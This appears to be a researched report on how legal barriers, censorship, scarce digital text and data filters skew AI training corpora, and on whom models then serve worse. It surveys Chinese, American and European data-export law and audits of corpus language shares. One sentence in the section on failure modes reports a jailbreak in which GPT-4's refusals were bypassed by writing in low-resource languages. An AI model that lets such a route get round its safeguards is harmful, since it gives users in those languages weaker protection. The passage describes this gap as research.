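# How One-Way Data Flows Shape Which Populations AI Systems Serve

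## The claim and what would test it

In a one-way data flow, one party can use another's data without giving access to its own, or data leave a community and little benefit comes back. These flows affect AI systems because the systems learn from examples. A system that has learned from millions of pages about one country and a few hundred about another will probably be more accurate about the first, and it may also treat that country's habits as the norm.

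The claim built on this idea has four steps. First, a barrier or gap keeps developers from getting a population's data. Second, the training corpus (the text, images or records from which a model learns) therefore over-represents other populations. Third, the model's behaviour reflects that imbalance. Fourth, the system serves people whose data is missing worse than it serves others.

Each link in this argument can be true even if the next is false. A corpus may have little text about a small country but still enough to answer the questions people there ask. A model may pick up foreign habits that do its users no harm. A count of documents by language is therefore evidence only about the corpus, not about the model or how well it serves people. Similarly, a test that finds a model weak in Amharic does not show whether missing data is the cause.

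### How a language model learns

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes their development in stages. Developers first collect raw material from across the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful pages and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. The next stage, pretraining, is by far the largest. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Whenever a prediction is off, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Weeks or months of this produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The base model has learned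 about a place such as Ethiopia or the United States only what helped it predict text that mentioned the place, because nobody enters facts directly.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In reinforcement learning, developers reward answers that people or another AI model prefer, or answers that a program confirms are correct, as in mathematics. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers published their data mixes, which commercial companies seldom do. For that family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports about 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion of post-training data, a ratio of roughly 130 to one.

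That ratio does not show which stage matters more, because a small amount of post-training data can change a model's behaviour a lot. On one influential view, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it format and style. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* by asking models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Post-training left most of the relevant information in place inside the models but changed how they used it in their answers. Adding 2,000 labelled examples to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

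Some effects of pretraining survive later training, though. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training and are built on a pretrained base. It describes two that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. For one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the model built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

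The data that show developers what users want are also skewed. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection of chatbot use. English accounted for 76.3% of them, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. One conversation was in Arabic, one in Hindi and one in Indonesian. A company that tunes its model to please the people in such a collection is mostly tuning it for English speakers.

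### Why a population's data are missing

Sometimes data exist, but law or censorship restricts access to them. China's rules on genetic data are the clearest legal example, while censorship is less clear-cut. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) describes censors who delete posts and ban accounts, citizens who keep quiet because they fear punishment, and governments that fill the space with their own text. China blocks Wikipedia, and Baidu Baike, which Yang describes as a government-backed alternative, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Chinese text is plentiful, but its range of views has narrowed, and a count of Chinese documents would not reveal that loss.

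In other cases there was never much to collect. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares two West African languages. Hausa has news services from the BBC and Voice of America, while Fongbe has hardly any digital presence, so it can be absent from a corpus without any government forbidding anything. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes how this kind of absence sustains itself. Languages with more text online get better models, which attract users and research money, and both lead to further development, in a cycle that began with English far ahead.

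Developers also discard data, using automatic filters to remove junk from web text and keep what they judge to be "high-quality". *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) ran American high school newspapers through the kind of filter used for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The filter favoured writing from schools in urban, better-educated areas with more expensive homes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Only 0.007% of documents in one widely used corpus contained it, and 13 of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to remove it than mainstream white English. A count by country or by language would still class its speakers as well represented, because the United States supplies an enormous amount of training text.

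*Data Caricatures* also gives a general reason to be cautious about counts, because the texts that seem to represent a group in a corpus may be mostly other people's imitations of it. Of the texts in a filtered corpus that showed features of the variety, native speakers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company marketing accounts.

The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. A change in the law can release records that already exist, but it does not help with a language that few people have written down. A developer can loosen a filter without government permission.

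### Two meanings of "one-way"

The phrase has a national meaning and a communal one, and they predict trouble for different people.

In the national sense, a one-way flow means that a country takes in data from abroad and lets none out. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, describe a "one-way asymmetry" in which China keeps its population's genomic data while its researchers use open databases elsewhere. Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024), in *China and Medical AI*, take much the same view of biological data in general. If they are right, a medical system built abroad would have been trained on little data from Chinese patients and might suit them badly, but a Chinese developer could train on data from both Chinese and foreign patients. Chinese patients might therefore be served well by domestic systems. For this kind of flow, we can judge whether a population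 is well served only after specifying whose system we mean.

The flow of text is also less one-way than the flow of genomic data. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored and state-made text from authoritarian states affects AI built in democracies, and that data from democracies help authoritarian governments build tools of repression.

In the communal sense, someone takes a community's data and the community gets little in return. Schuerger and colleagues cite findings by Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that Chinese government programmes, including some in Xinjiang and Tibet, collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from millions of people without informed consent. In 2021 two scientific journals retracted papers that used DNA from Uyghurs in Xinjiang, over ethical concerns about how the researchers had obtained it.

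The four-link chain fits this situation poorly because those people are in the data. Their complaint is about consent and who benefits, and collecting more of their DNA would not resolve it. If a community appears in plenty of records but gets nothing useful from the systems trained on them, the chain breaks at the last link, between what a model has learned and what it does for anyone.

### What it means to be served

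*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "quality-of-service harms" for differences in how useful a model is to people from different social groups. Usefulness has several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Four outcomes can be measured separately.

Accuracy is the most familiar measure of how well AI systems serve a population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may well have changed.

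The values a model expresses are a separate matter, because they show up in questions that have no factual answer. *Value Drifts* (2025) contrasts "What is the current immigration rate?", which calls for a fact, with a question about whether to stop immigration, which calls for a judgment. A model could give the correct rate for every country and still judge the policy as one country's voters would. Yang reports that ChatGPT offered more praise when asked in Chinese why Mao Zedong was a great leader than when asked in English.

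A default is what a model assumes when the user doesn't specify. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", that named no country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts used China's. These figures don't measure error, since an American asking in English would want American rules. The same reply would give a German or a Kenyan another country's law. Under the scoring rule in *WildSEEK* (2026), if nothing in the question points to the United States, an answer loses credit for treating American agencies or dollar amounts as the norm, unless it clearly says that it is describing American practice.

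Failure modes are the ways a system goes wrong, including when its safeguards stop working. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this training works less well in languages with little digital text. Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's refusals by using such languages. Speakers of those languages get a product with weaker safeguards, even when its ordinary answers are good.

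These outcomes do diverge in practice. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient, with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the severity almost identically in every language, averaging between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, so a test of medical understanding would have found nothing wrong. But it advised going to the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones.

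Wong's explanation is that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs. This is plausible, since adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the Hindi figure from zero to 73.3%. But if the inferred country were the only cause, naming the United States should have produced similar rates across languages, and the rate was 40% in English and 96.7% in Chinese. The result comes from one model and one set of symptoms, so it shows that accuracy and defaults can diverge, but not how often they do.

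### What would count against the claim

If the chain holds, a system should work better for populations with a larger share of the training data, even among countries of similar wealth. Adding a population's data should also improve the system for that population.

Early evidence suggests that adding data helps, but only slightly. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) further trained a model on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish, then tested how well it could simulate the way people in different countries answer questions about values. Accuracy rose for all six language groups, by about 1.6% on average, but stayed flat or fell on some questions. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites a study in which culturally relevant training data brought a gain of a few percentage points but left most of the gap in place. Perhaps further training cannot make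 up for what pretraining lacked. Or perhaps language is too coarse a category, since many countries speak Arabic and a model trained on text from one may learn little about another.

A well-represented group that gets poor service would count against the claim, and English-speaking Canadians may be such a group. Wang and Suresh mention a press report of Canadian accountants correcting AI advice that had applied American tax rules to their clients. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that English is well represented and Canada is not, but this reply works only if one chooses the unit of counting, such as language or country, before looking at the results. Otherwise any badly served group can be redescribed as underrepresented.

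The opposite case, a group that is absent from the data but served well, would be stronger evidence against the claim. It could happen if models apply what they learn from one language or set of patients to another. The nearly equal severity scores in Wong's test are weak evidence of this, because all six languages tested have very many speakers.

A rival explanation is that developers' choices matter more than a population's share of the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions. The models' answers followed the mixture, as the claim predicts. On questions covered in training, they also exaggerated its imbalance, and by how much depended more on the training method than on the model or the pair of groups.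 Two developers with identical data could therefore produce models that favour the majority to quite different degrees.

The developer's nationality seems to matter less than one might guess. When Wang and Suresh forced a single answer to English prompts, the Chinese-built models chose American rules 81.1% of the time, and the American-built ones 69.6%. This looks like an effect of English text, in which a phrase such as "income tax" probably appears near American agencies more often than near any others. Wang and Suresh caution that their audit cannot separate the effects of pretraining data from those of human feedback, translation or hidden settings that the companies apply.

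National wealth is harder to rule out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models recall facts less well for lower-income countries. But those countries also tend to put less text online, and the school newspaper study shows that wealth and inclusion go together even within the United States. A convincing test needs places where wealth and the amount of text diverge, such as a poor country with a large written record or a rich country with a small one.

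Even a good comparison of that sort requires knowing what the model was trained on, and outsiders don't know this for the leading commercial systems. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini yielded more usable Hausa and Fongbe text than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A difference in training data would explain this result, but neither company publishes the share of each language in its corpus, so the study could not test this explanation.

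## Laws that decide which data cross borders

Law is the easiest to document of the reasons a population's data go missing, because governments publish their rules. Data localization rules require organisations to keep data in a country, or to notify a regulator or get its approval before exporting them. China's rules are among the most layered of this kind. Most use thresholds, forms and waiting times rather than outright bans, so their effect on an AI developer depends on which records it wants.

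### How personal data leave China

Nye and Sun list the three routes that China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law offers for sending personal data abroad: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator; a standard contract between exporter and recipient; and certification by an approved body. Each route requires the person's separate consent.

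The security assessment and the standard contract require very different amounts of effort. A security assessment takes several months, according to *Strategic Compliance* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis's guide for drug companies. Officials consider whether the transfer is necessary, what risks it poses to national security, and how well the recipient will protect the data. An exporter using the standard contract signs the official text, writes an assessment of the privacy risks and files both with the provincial regulator within ten working days.

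The route depends on how many people the data describe and whether the data are sensitive, which includes medical and biometric information. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) set the current thresholds. The thresholds apply to the total number of people whose data an exporter has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

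| People whose data have left since 1 January | Route |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, nothing sensitive | None of the three |
| 100,000 to 1 million, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, sensitive data | Standard contract or certification |
| More than 1 million, nothing sensitive | Security assessment |
| More than 10,000, sensitive data | Security assessment |

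Some transfers need none of these routes, such as those necessary for a hotel booking, a cross-border payment or protecting someone's life in an emergency. Personal data that a company collected abroad and brought to China for processing are also exempt, as long as the company has not added personal data from China.

Any export needs an assessment, whatever the numbers, if the exporter runs critical infrastructure or holds "important data", a category that the Data Security Law created in 2021 for information under tighter state control. Under Article 2 of the 2024 provisions, however, an exporter need not apply for an assessment of important data unless a government department or locality has announced or published that the data are important. Nye and Sun write that genomic data on China's population count as potentially important by default. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies not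 to assume that health data are important just because they concern health. The wording of Article 2 fits the firm's view better, though a cautious hospital might still wait for an official answer.

The 2024 provisions relaxed the Cyberspace Administration of China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), which introduced the assessment. Under the 2022 measures, exporters needed an assessment once they had sent abroad ordinary personal data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. The 2024 provisions raised that threshold to one million and shortened the counting period. They also ended the requirement that any company handling data on more than a million people get an assessment for every export of personal data.

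China eased its data rules in 2024, but hospitals gained much less than online shops did. The threshold for sensitive data, which includes the medical records that AI learns from, stayed at 10,000 people, and only the counting period changed.

### The separate regime for genetic data

China has had special rules since 1998 for human genetic resources, its legal term for human samples and the genetic information derived from them. Nye and Sun write that strict controls have kept both samples and sequencing data in the country for more than 25 years. But according to 顾, 朱 and colleagues in *《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）》亮点快评*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, officials began to apply the 1998 measures actively only after 2015. *简评我国人类遗传资源的法律规制现状*, from another Chinese law firm, Guantao, adds that the rules before 2019 focused on exports of physical samples and did not regulate giving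 genetic information to foreigners. The legal barrier to sharing sequence data with foreigners, which is the data an AI developer would want, thus dates from well after 1998.

China's State Council set the current restrictions in its 2019 regulations on human genetic resources (*中华人民共和国人类遗传资源管理条例*). Article 7 bars foreign organisations and individuals, and institutions that they set up or control, from collecting or storing Chinese genetic resources in China or sending them abroad. They can research these resources only with a Chinese partner institution, and the partners must first obtain approval.

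Article 24 sets the terms of the partnership. Chinese researchers must take a substantive part throughout, and the Chinese side must have full access to all records and data and receive a backup copy. If the work leads to a patent, the partners own it jointly. These terms govern who benefits as well as who has access.

Under Article 28, an institution that gives genetic information to a foreign party outside such a partnership must file with the government and submit another backup copy. If the transfer might affect public health, national security or the public interest, it must also pass a security review. An institution that skips the filing faces a fine of 500,000 to 1 million yuan, and one that skips a required review faces up to 5 million, or more if it has made large illegal gains. Article 57 of the Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, repeats the duty to report and submit a backup.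 Nye and Sun point out that one transfer can violate both the law and the regulations, and that the penalties add up.

What counts as genetic information depends on more detailed rules. In the Ministry of Science and Technology's *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), the implementing rules for the 2019 regulations, the term covers gene and genome data and excludes clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. A chest X-ray is personal data and can be hard to export, but it has never needed a genetic licence under these rules. The same document requires a security review for exome or genome sequences from more than 500 people. (An exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins.)

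### One hospital's 200,000 records

Suppose a Shanghai hospital wants to send 200,000 patient records, 2,000 of which include genome sequences, to a foreign company that is training a diagnostic model.

All 200,000 records contain sensitive personal data, so the batch exceeds the 10,000-person threshold and needs a security assessment. Replacing the names with codes would not change this, because the institution keeps the table that links codes to patients and the data still count as personal, as Morgan Lewis explains for clinical trials. Sending fewer than 10,000 records a year would avoid the assessment, but the transfer would take more than twenty years.

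A hospital in a pilot free trade zone might be able to export data more easily. These zones can publish a "negative list" of data that still need one of the three routes, and any data not on the list can leave the country without them. But if the authorities class the hospital as a critical infrastructure operator, it needs an assessment to export even a single record.

Consent may be the harder problem. The hospital needs each patient's separate agreement to the export, and a patient treated five years ago probably never gave it. Morgan Lewis recommends that companies include this consent in the forms at the start of a trial so that they do not have to ask participants for it later. For a large archive of old records, contacting the patients could take longer than the official procedure.

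The genetic rules apply because the data include 2,000 sequenced patients. The hospital must provide the data, since it is the Chinese party. Under the 2023 rules, it reports the purpose, the recipient and the risks to the government and submits a backup. It must also pass the security review because the data cover more than 500 people. If the hospital and the company instead set up a joint research project, they apply together for approval, which normally takes up to 20 working days and can take ten more. They can then share the genetic information that the project produces without a separate report, if their agreement allows it. The company would have to accept Chinese participation throughout the project and joint ownership of any patents.

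The company could avoid the genetic rules by leaving out the sequences, and it would lose little if its model reads CT scans. But it would still face the security assessment, even if it only viewed the scans remotely. *China's HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the internet regulator also counts data stored in China as exported when someone abroad can query or download it. Training the model inside the hospital, for example by federated learning, would keep the records where they are.

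None of the steps in this example is an outright ban. A large company with a Chinese partner could complete them all, but a university group with a two-year grant might never start. The law therefore probably affects which developers get Chinese patient data as much as it affects whether any developer gets it.

### What changed in 2026

The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, took over the genetic licensing in 2024. It published a draft revision of the implementing rules on 8 May 2026 and the final version on 11 November, effective the same day. Morgan Lewis called the draft major relief for companies, while Nye and Sun saw it as an attempt to expand the state's access to genetic information.

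The second article of the 2023 rules already excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. Morgan Lewis nonetheless describes those rules as covering such data and lists the exclusion among the main changes. Gu, You and colleagues, also of Han Kun, noted in their commentary on the 2023 rules that ultrasound and CT images fell outside the definition.

The National Health Commission's May 2026 draft, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）*, is even wider in one respect. Article 3 excludes only "pure" clinical data and counts disease information linked to a sequence as genetic information. In the Shanghai example, a sequenced patient's diagnosis would fall under the genetic rules along with the sequence.

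The dispute over depositing data has a similar explanation. Article 39 of the draft requires authors to submit genetic information to the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state repository in Beijing, before they disclose it in a paper or at a conference. Nye and Sun read this as a mandate that channels data to the state. Gu, Zheng and colleagues read it as a simplification, because submitting the data also completes the required report, whereas the existing procedure can take one to two weeks.

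The older texts support part of each reading. The 2023 rules already required authors to give the government a backup copy, so the draft did not create the state's claim to the data. It reduced the paperwork and named a central repository to receive the copy. A genomics archive can probably do more with sequences than a licensing office can, which supports Nye and Sun's point about the state's capacity more than their point about its legal powers. The article would not apply to the Shanghai hospital's transfer to a company, which would require the ordinary report and backup.

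Other clauses in the draft do loosen the rules:

- A research team would need approval to collect samples for a large population study only above 10,000 people, up from 3,000.
- An institution would count as foreign only if foreigners held at least half of its shares or similar rights. Under the 2023 rules, a smaller stake was enough if it came with strong influence over decisions.
- Authors could use genetic information that is already public without reporting it again.

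The second of these could matter for AI, because a Chinese company with foreign minority investors could then collect genetic data in China itself.

But some of the easing favours data that stay in the country. The draft provides for confirmation by the next working day for filings of international clinical trials, but only if no genetic information leaves the country. It would also narrow an exemption for research partners, who could skip a separate report only if their original application had named the foreign recipient.

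The final rules keep the draft's basic structure. Foreigners still may not collect or store genetic resources in China, and international research projects still need approval, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026). *新修订《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则》公布* (李, 2026), also from Xinhua, counts 61 articles, one more than in the draft, and mentions simplified procedures in the chapter on sending information abroad. Neither report mentions the deposit clause, the 50% test or the 10,000-person threshold, so the evidence for these details is still the draft.

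### Is the flow one-way?

The asymmetry argument comes mainly from policy researchers in Washington. Schuerger and colleagues made it in 2024 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and Nye and Sun made it in 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. Both groups were writing about American competitiveness, and they focused much more on which country will lead in biotechnology than on which patients will get good care.

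Schuerger and colleagues start with GenBank, a database of genetic sequences that the US government maintains. Anyone in the world can download and reuse its contents, whereas foreign researchers need permission or a Chinese partner to use most data in Chinese repositories. Schuerger's team concludes that access to more biological data makes more powerful medical AI possible, and that China could gain an economic lead.

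Nye and Sun add that some foreign data flow into China through business. Their main example is BGI, a Chinese sequencing company whose prenatal blood test was sold in at least 52 countries. BGI says 8.4 million women had taken the test by 2021. Reuters found that the China National GeneBank, which BGI operates, stored genomic data from more than 500 women tested abroad. Nye and Sun acknowledge that nobody knows how much foreign data reach China in this way. BGI has denied giving data from the test to the Chinese authorities for security or defence purposes.

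Schuerger and colleagues' argument accurately describes legal access to open databases, but the link it draws from access to better AI is weaker. They support their case with policy documents and counts of research papers, in which the United States narrowly led in 2021, but neither measures how well a model works. They also mention that American companies have to make agreements with hospitals to get certain kinds of data. Hospital records were never as freely available as GenBank, and a diagnostic model needs those records more than it needs genetic sequences alone.

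*Balancing openness and control*, from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, instead describes China's approach as "managed openness". In this account, China permits exchanges that help its drug industry and clinical research but withholds data it considers sensitive for security. The paper points to publicly disclosed approvals and cancer research partnerships. It cites a January 2023 news report about a cancer collaboration whose data transfer was the first approved under the new assessment system.

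The Atlantic Council agrees with CSET and Jamestown that the system limits the global pooling of data and gives the state a veto, but it treats access as a matter of degree, which varies with the type of data and the partner. That fits the Shanghai example better than the view that access is closed. The Atlantic Council expects companies to build separate "China-for-China" health AI, trained and run inside the country. If that prediction is right, foreign companies' systems could also serve Chinese patients well, through versions that exist only in China.

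### The American turn

The United States has since restricted foreign access to some of its own data. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Researchers have to apply to use these databases, which hold detailed data on individual patients and volunteers. GenBank is a separate, open collection.

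The Justice Department's bulk-data rule took effect in the same month. It restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", including China. According to Nye and Sun, it prohibits transfers of human genomic data on as few as 100 people, even if the data are anonymised. They also report that in June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, stopped new trials that would send patients' living cells abroad for genetic modification. An earlier exemption had let laboratories in China process trial samples.

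In the Shanghai example, the Chinese hospital would need a report and a review to send 2,000 genomes to an American developer, but an American hospital normally could not send them to a Chinese developer at all. For this pair of countries and this kind of data, the American rule is now stricter. Nye and Sun instead stress, also correctly, that China's licensing applies to every foreign party, while the American restrictions apply only to a short list of states that includes no allies.

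The United States and China now both restrict foreign access to detailed patient data. Chinese developers can therefore make much the same complaint about the United States that CSET made about China, that a foreign government is withholding data their models need. Access to open sequence databases is still asymmetric. The limits on patient data probably make each country's medical AI rely more on domestic training data. How well that AI serves patients in third countries may then depend on which of the two countries supplies their hospitals, unless developers in one of them can obtain those patients' records.

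### Europe's two pressures

European law aims to protect privacy and applies to domestic and foreign developers alike. In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paused a plan to train its models on public posts by adults in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to wait. Meta went ahead in May 2025 and gave users a form to object. It had argued that without such posts its models would not properly understand European languages and cultures.

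Here Meta makes the four-step claim itself, and it had a commercial reason to do so. Much European text is available without Facebook, in newspapers, books and government documents. Social media posts would add slang, humour and talk of current events, especially in smaller languages with few other sources of informal writing, so Meta's argument is more plausible for Maltese than for German. It also differs from the argument about China, because a privacy rule that keeps Europeans' posts out of training keeps them out of European models too.

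By contrast, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or guide medical decisions, to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company that trained a diagnostic tool only on American patients might have to show that its data suit a hospital in Portugal. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

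The two kinds of law can conflict. A developer may need local records to meet a duty like Article 10, while another law prevents it from getting them. It can then find a local partner, train where the records are, or stay out of the market. If it stays out, the population keeps its data but goes without a product that may or may not have been good.

### The case for walls

The simplest argument for restricting data exports is that a regulator has little power over a copy in another country. China's 2019 regulations require written consent to the collection of genetic resources and let people withdraw at any time without conditions. If a patient withdraws, a hospital can delete the file from its own servers, but it cannot easily make a foreign company delete its copy, and removing the file's influence from a trained model is even harder.

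Supporters also point to past and present exploitation. *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026), an article in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, reports that customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a network in 2025 that had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women out of the country. The network had operated across 23 provincial-level regions and earned over 30 million yuan. The case shows that a market for such samples exists, but not whether any of them were used in AI.

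Limits on sending genetic data abroad protect people from foreigners but not from their own government. Article 16 of China's 2019 regulations allows the state to use stored genetic resources for public health, national security or the public interest. The mass collection of DNA in Xinjiang and Tibet, which Schuerger and colleagues describe, took place within the country. The benefit-sharing in Article 24 goes to Chinese institutions, and the patients who gave the samples have no share in the patents.

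Some communities have tried to keep that control themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of Māori speech and used them to build its own speech recognition. Its data licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and the use has to benefit Māori people. This kind of arrangement addresses the complaint about consent and benefit in the communal meaning of "one-way", without cutting the community off from AI. But it requires an organisation with the skill to build the system or to bargain with someone who can.

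India's MIDAS project (Medical Imaging Datasets for India) prepares Indian medical images for training AI. Without such work, a localization law may keep records in the country in a form that domestic developers cannot use either.

### From statutes to models

Legal texts are good evidence about the barrier itself, the first link in the chain, but they can mislead because a rule may not be enforced. A researcher who dated China's barrier to 1998 would look for its effects 17 years before officials began to apply the rules actively, and about two decades before the rules for genetic information.

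Data export laws are weak evidence about what data AI systems are trained on. These laws mostly concern files that somebody has to hand over, such as patient records, genetic sequences and customer data. Language models learn largely from public web pages, which export licences barely affect. If a chatbot handles Chinese social customs badly, censorship or the developer's filters are likelier causes than the Personal Information Protection Law. Data localization should matter most for medical AI, but it is unclear whether records from Taiwan, Singapore or Chinese patients in California could replace those that a foreign developer fails to get from Shanghai.

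No published study appears to link a localization law to a measured change in a model's behaviour. One could test two versions of a foreign diagnostic model on the same Chinese patients, one from before its developer received approval to use Chinese records and one from after. The developer would have to hold everything else constant and disclose what it trained on. Researchers might also compare projects just below China's 500-person limit for sequence data with slightly larger ones, which, unlike the smaller projects, had to undergo a review. They would need the files of approved, refused and abandoned transfers, and the abandoned ones seldom leave a public record.

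## Who is counted in the training data

Researchers can test the second link in the chain, from missing data to a lopsided corpus, by counting what a corpus contains. The results depend heavily on what they count.

### How an audit works

Most audits of text start with language. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public web pages, supplies much of the text for open training corpora. It labels its pages by language using a program, Compact Language Detector 2. Such programs can assign only the languages they were built to recognise. Commonly used detectors recognise roughly the 200 largest, according to *GlotCC* (2024), and may mislabel a smaller language as a better-known relative. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in many languages, warns that Common Crawl's figures probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. These errors therefore mostly affect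 languages that already have little text online.

Audits of image datasets usually search the captions for place names. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that datasets with English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada, while Japan is the most represented country among images with Japanese captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) applied a similar search to a large public image dataset. Captions mentioned China more than any other country, but only 23% of the images with those captions showed a person, so most of them can teach a model little about what people in China look like.

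Many captions name no place. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) excludes these and calculates each country's share from the rest. This is reasonable but probably introduces a bias, because people seldom name their own country when they write for their neighbours. For example, a tourist's caption "street market in Kenya" gets a country tag, but an Ohio family's "our new kitchen" does not. Place tags may therefore understate the share of countries whose habits a model treats as the default.

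A third method traces text to its publisher, by web address or by matching it against a collection of known documents. Audits of C4, a widely used English web corpus, found that it leaned towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Knowing the publisher can also change how we interpret the number of pages in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) attributes 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one multilingual corpus to state media.

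The leading commercial developers don't release their training data, so auditors apply these methods to public datasets. A company may start from the same web archive, but it can drop some pages, repeat others, and add licensed books, user conversations or machine-written text in undisclosed amounts. The figures below therefore describe the data available to developers, and only roughly what any particular chatbot has learned from.

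### English and the other languages

English accounted for 41.06% of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 archive, according to *M-GATE*. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives a very similar figure for English and compares languages' shares of pages with their shares of the world's speakers. The last column divides page share by speaker share, so a language with equal shares would score 1.

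| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

By this measure, which includes second-language speakers, Japanese and German are better represented than English. Most people who speak English learned it as a second language, and counting only its 390 million native speakers would give English a ratio of nearly 9. Assamese, an Indian language with 23.6 million speakers, is at the other extreme, with 0.004% of the pages. English has well over 100 times as many pages per speaker, even if the detector missed some Assamese pages.

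Policy papers are likely to quote the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, which says that 19% of people speak English, while English makes up 45% of web addresses and 56% of open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The World Bank took the 45% from Common Crawl in July 2025, so it is not independent evidence. The 56% dates from April 2024 and counts datasets regardless of size. Measuring by volume changes little, since *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* puts English-only data at 57.4% and multilingual collections that include English at another 29.8%.

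W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages and gives English a larger share, 49.5% in August 2026. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* estimates that 15% of sites have several language versions, five on average, so a survey that assigned one language to each site would miss most of those versions. For video, the World Bank cites an estimate that only 21% of YouTube is in English. A model trained on video could therefore learn from a wider range of speakers, if its developer has access to YouTube's data.

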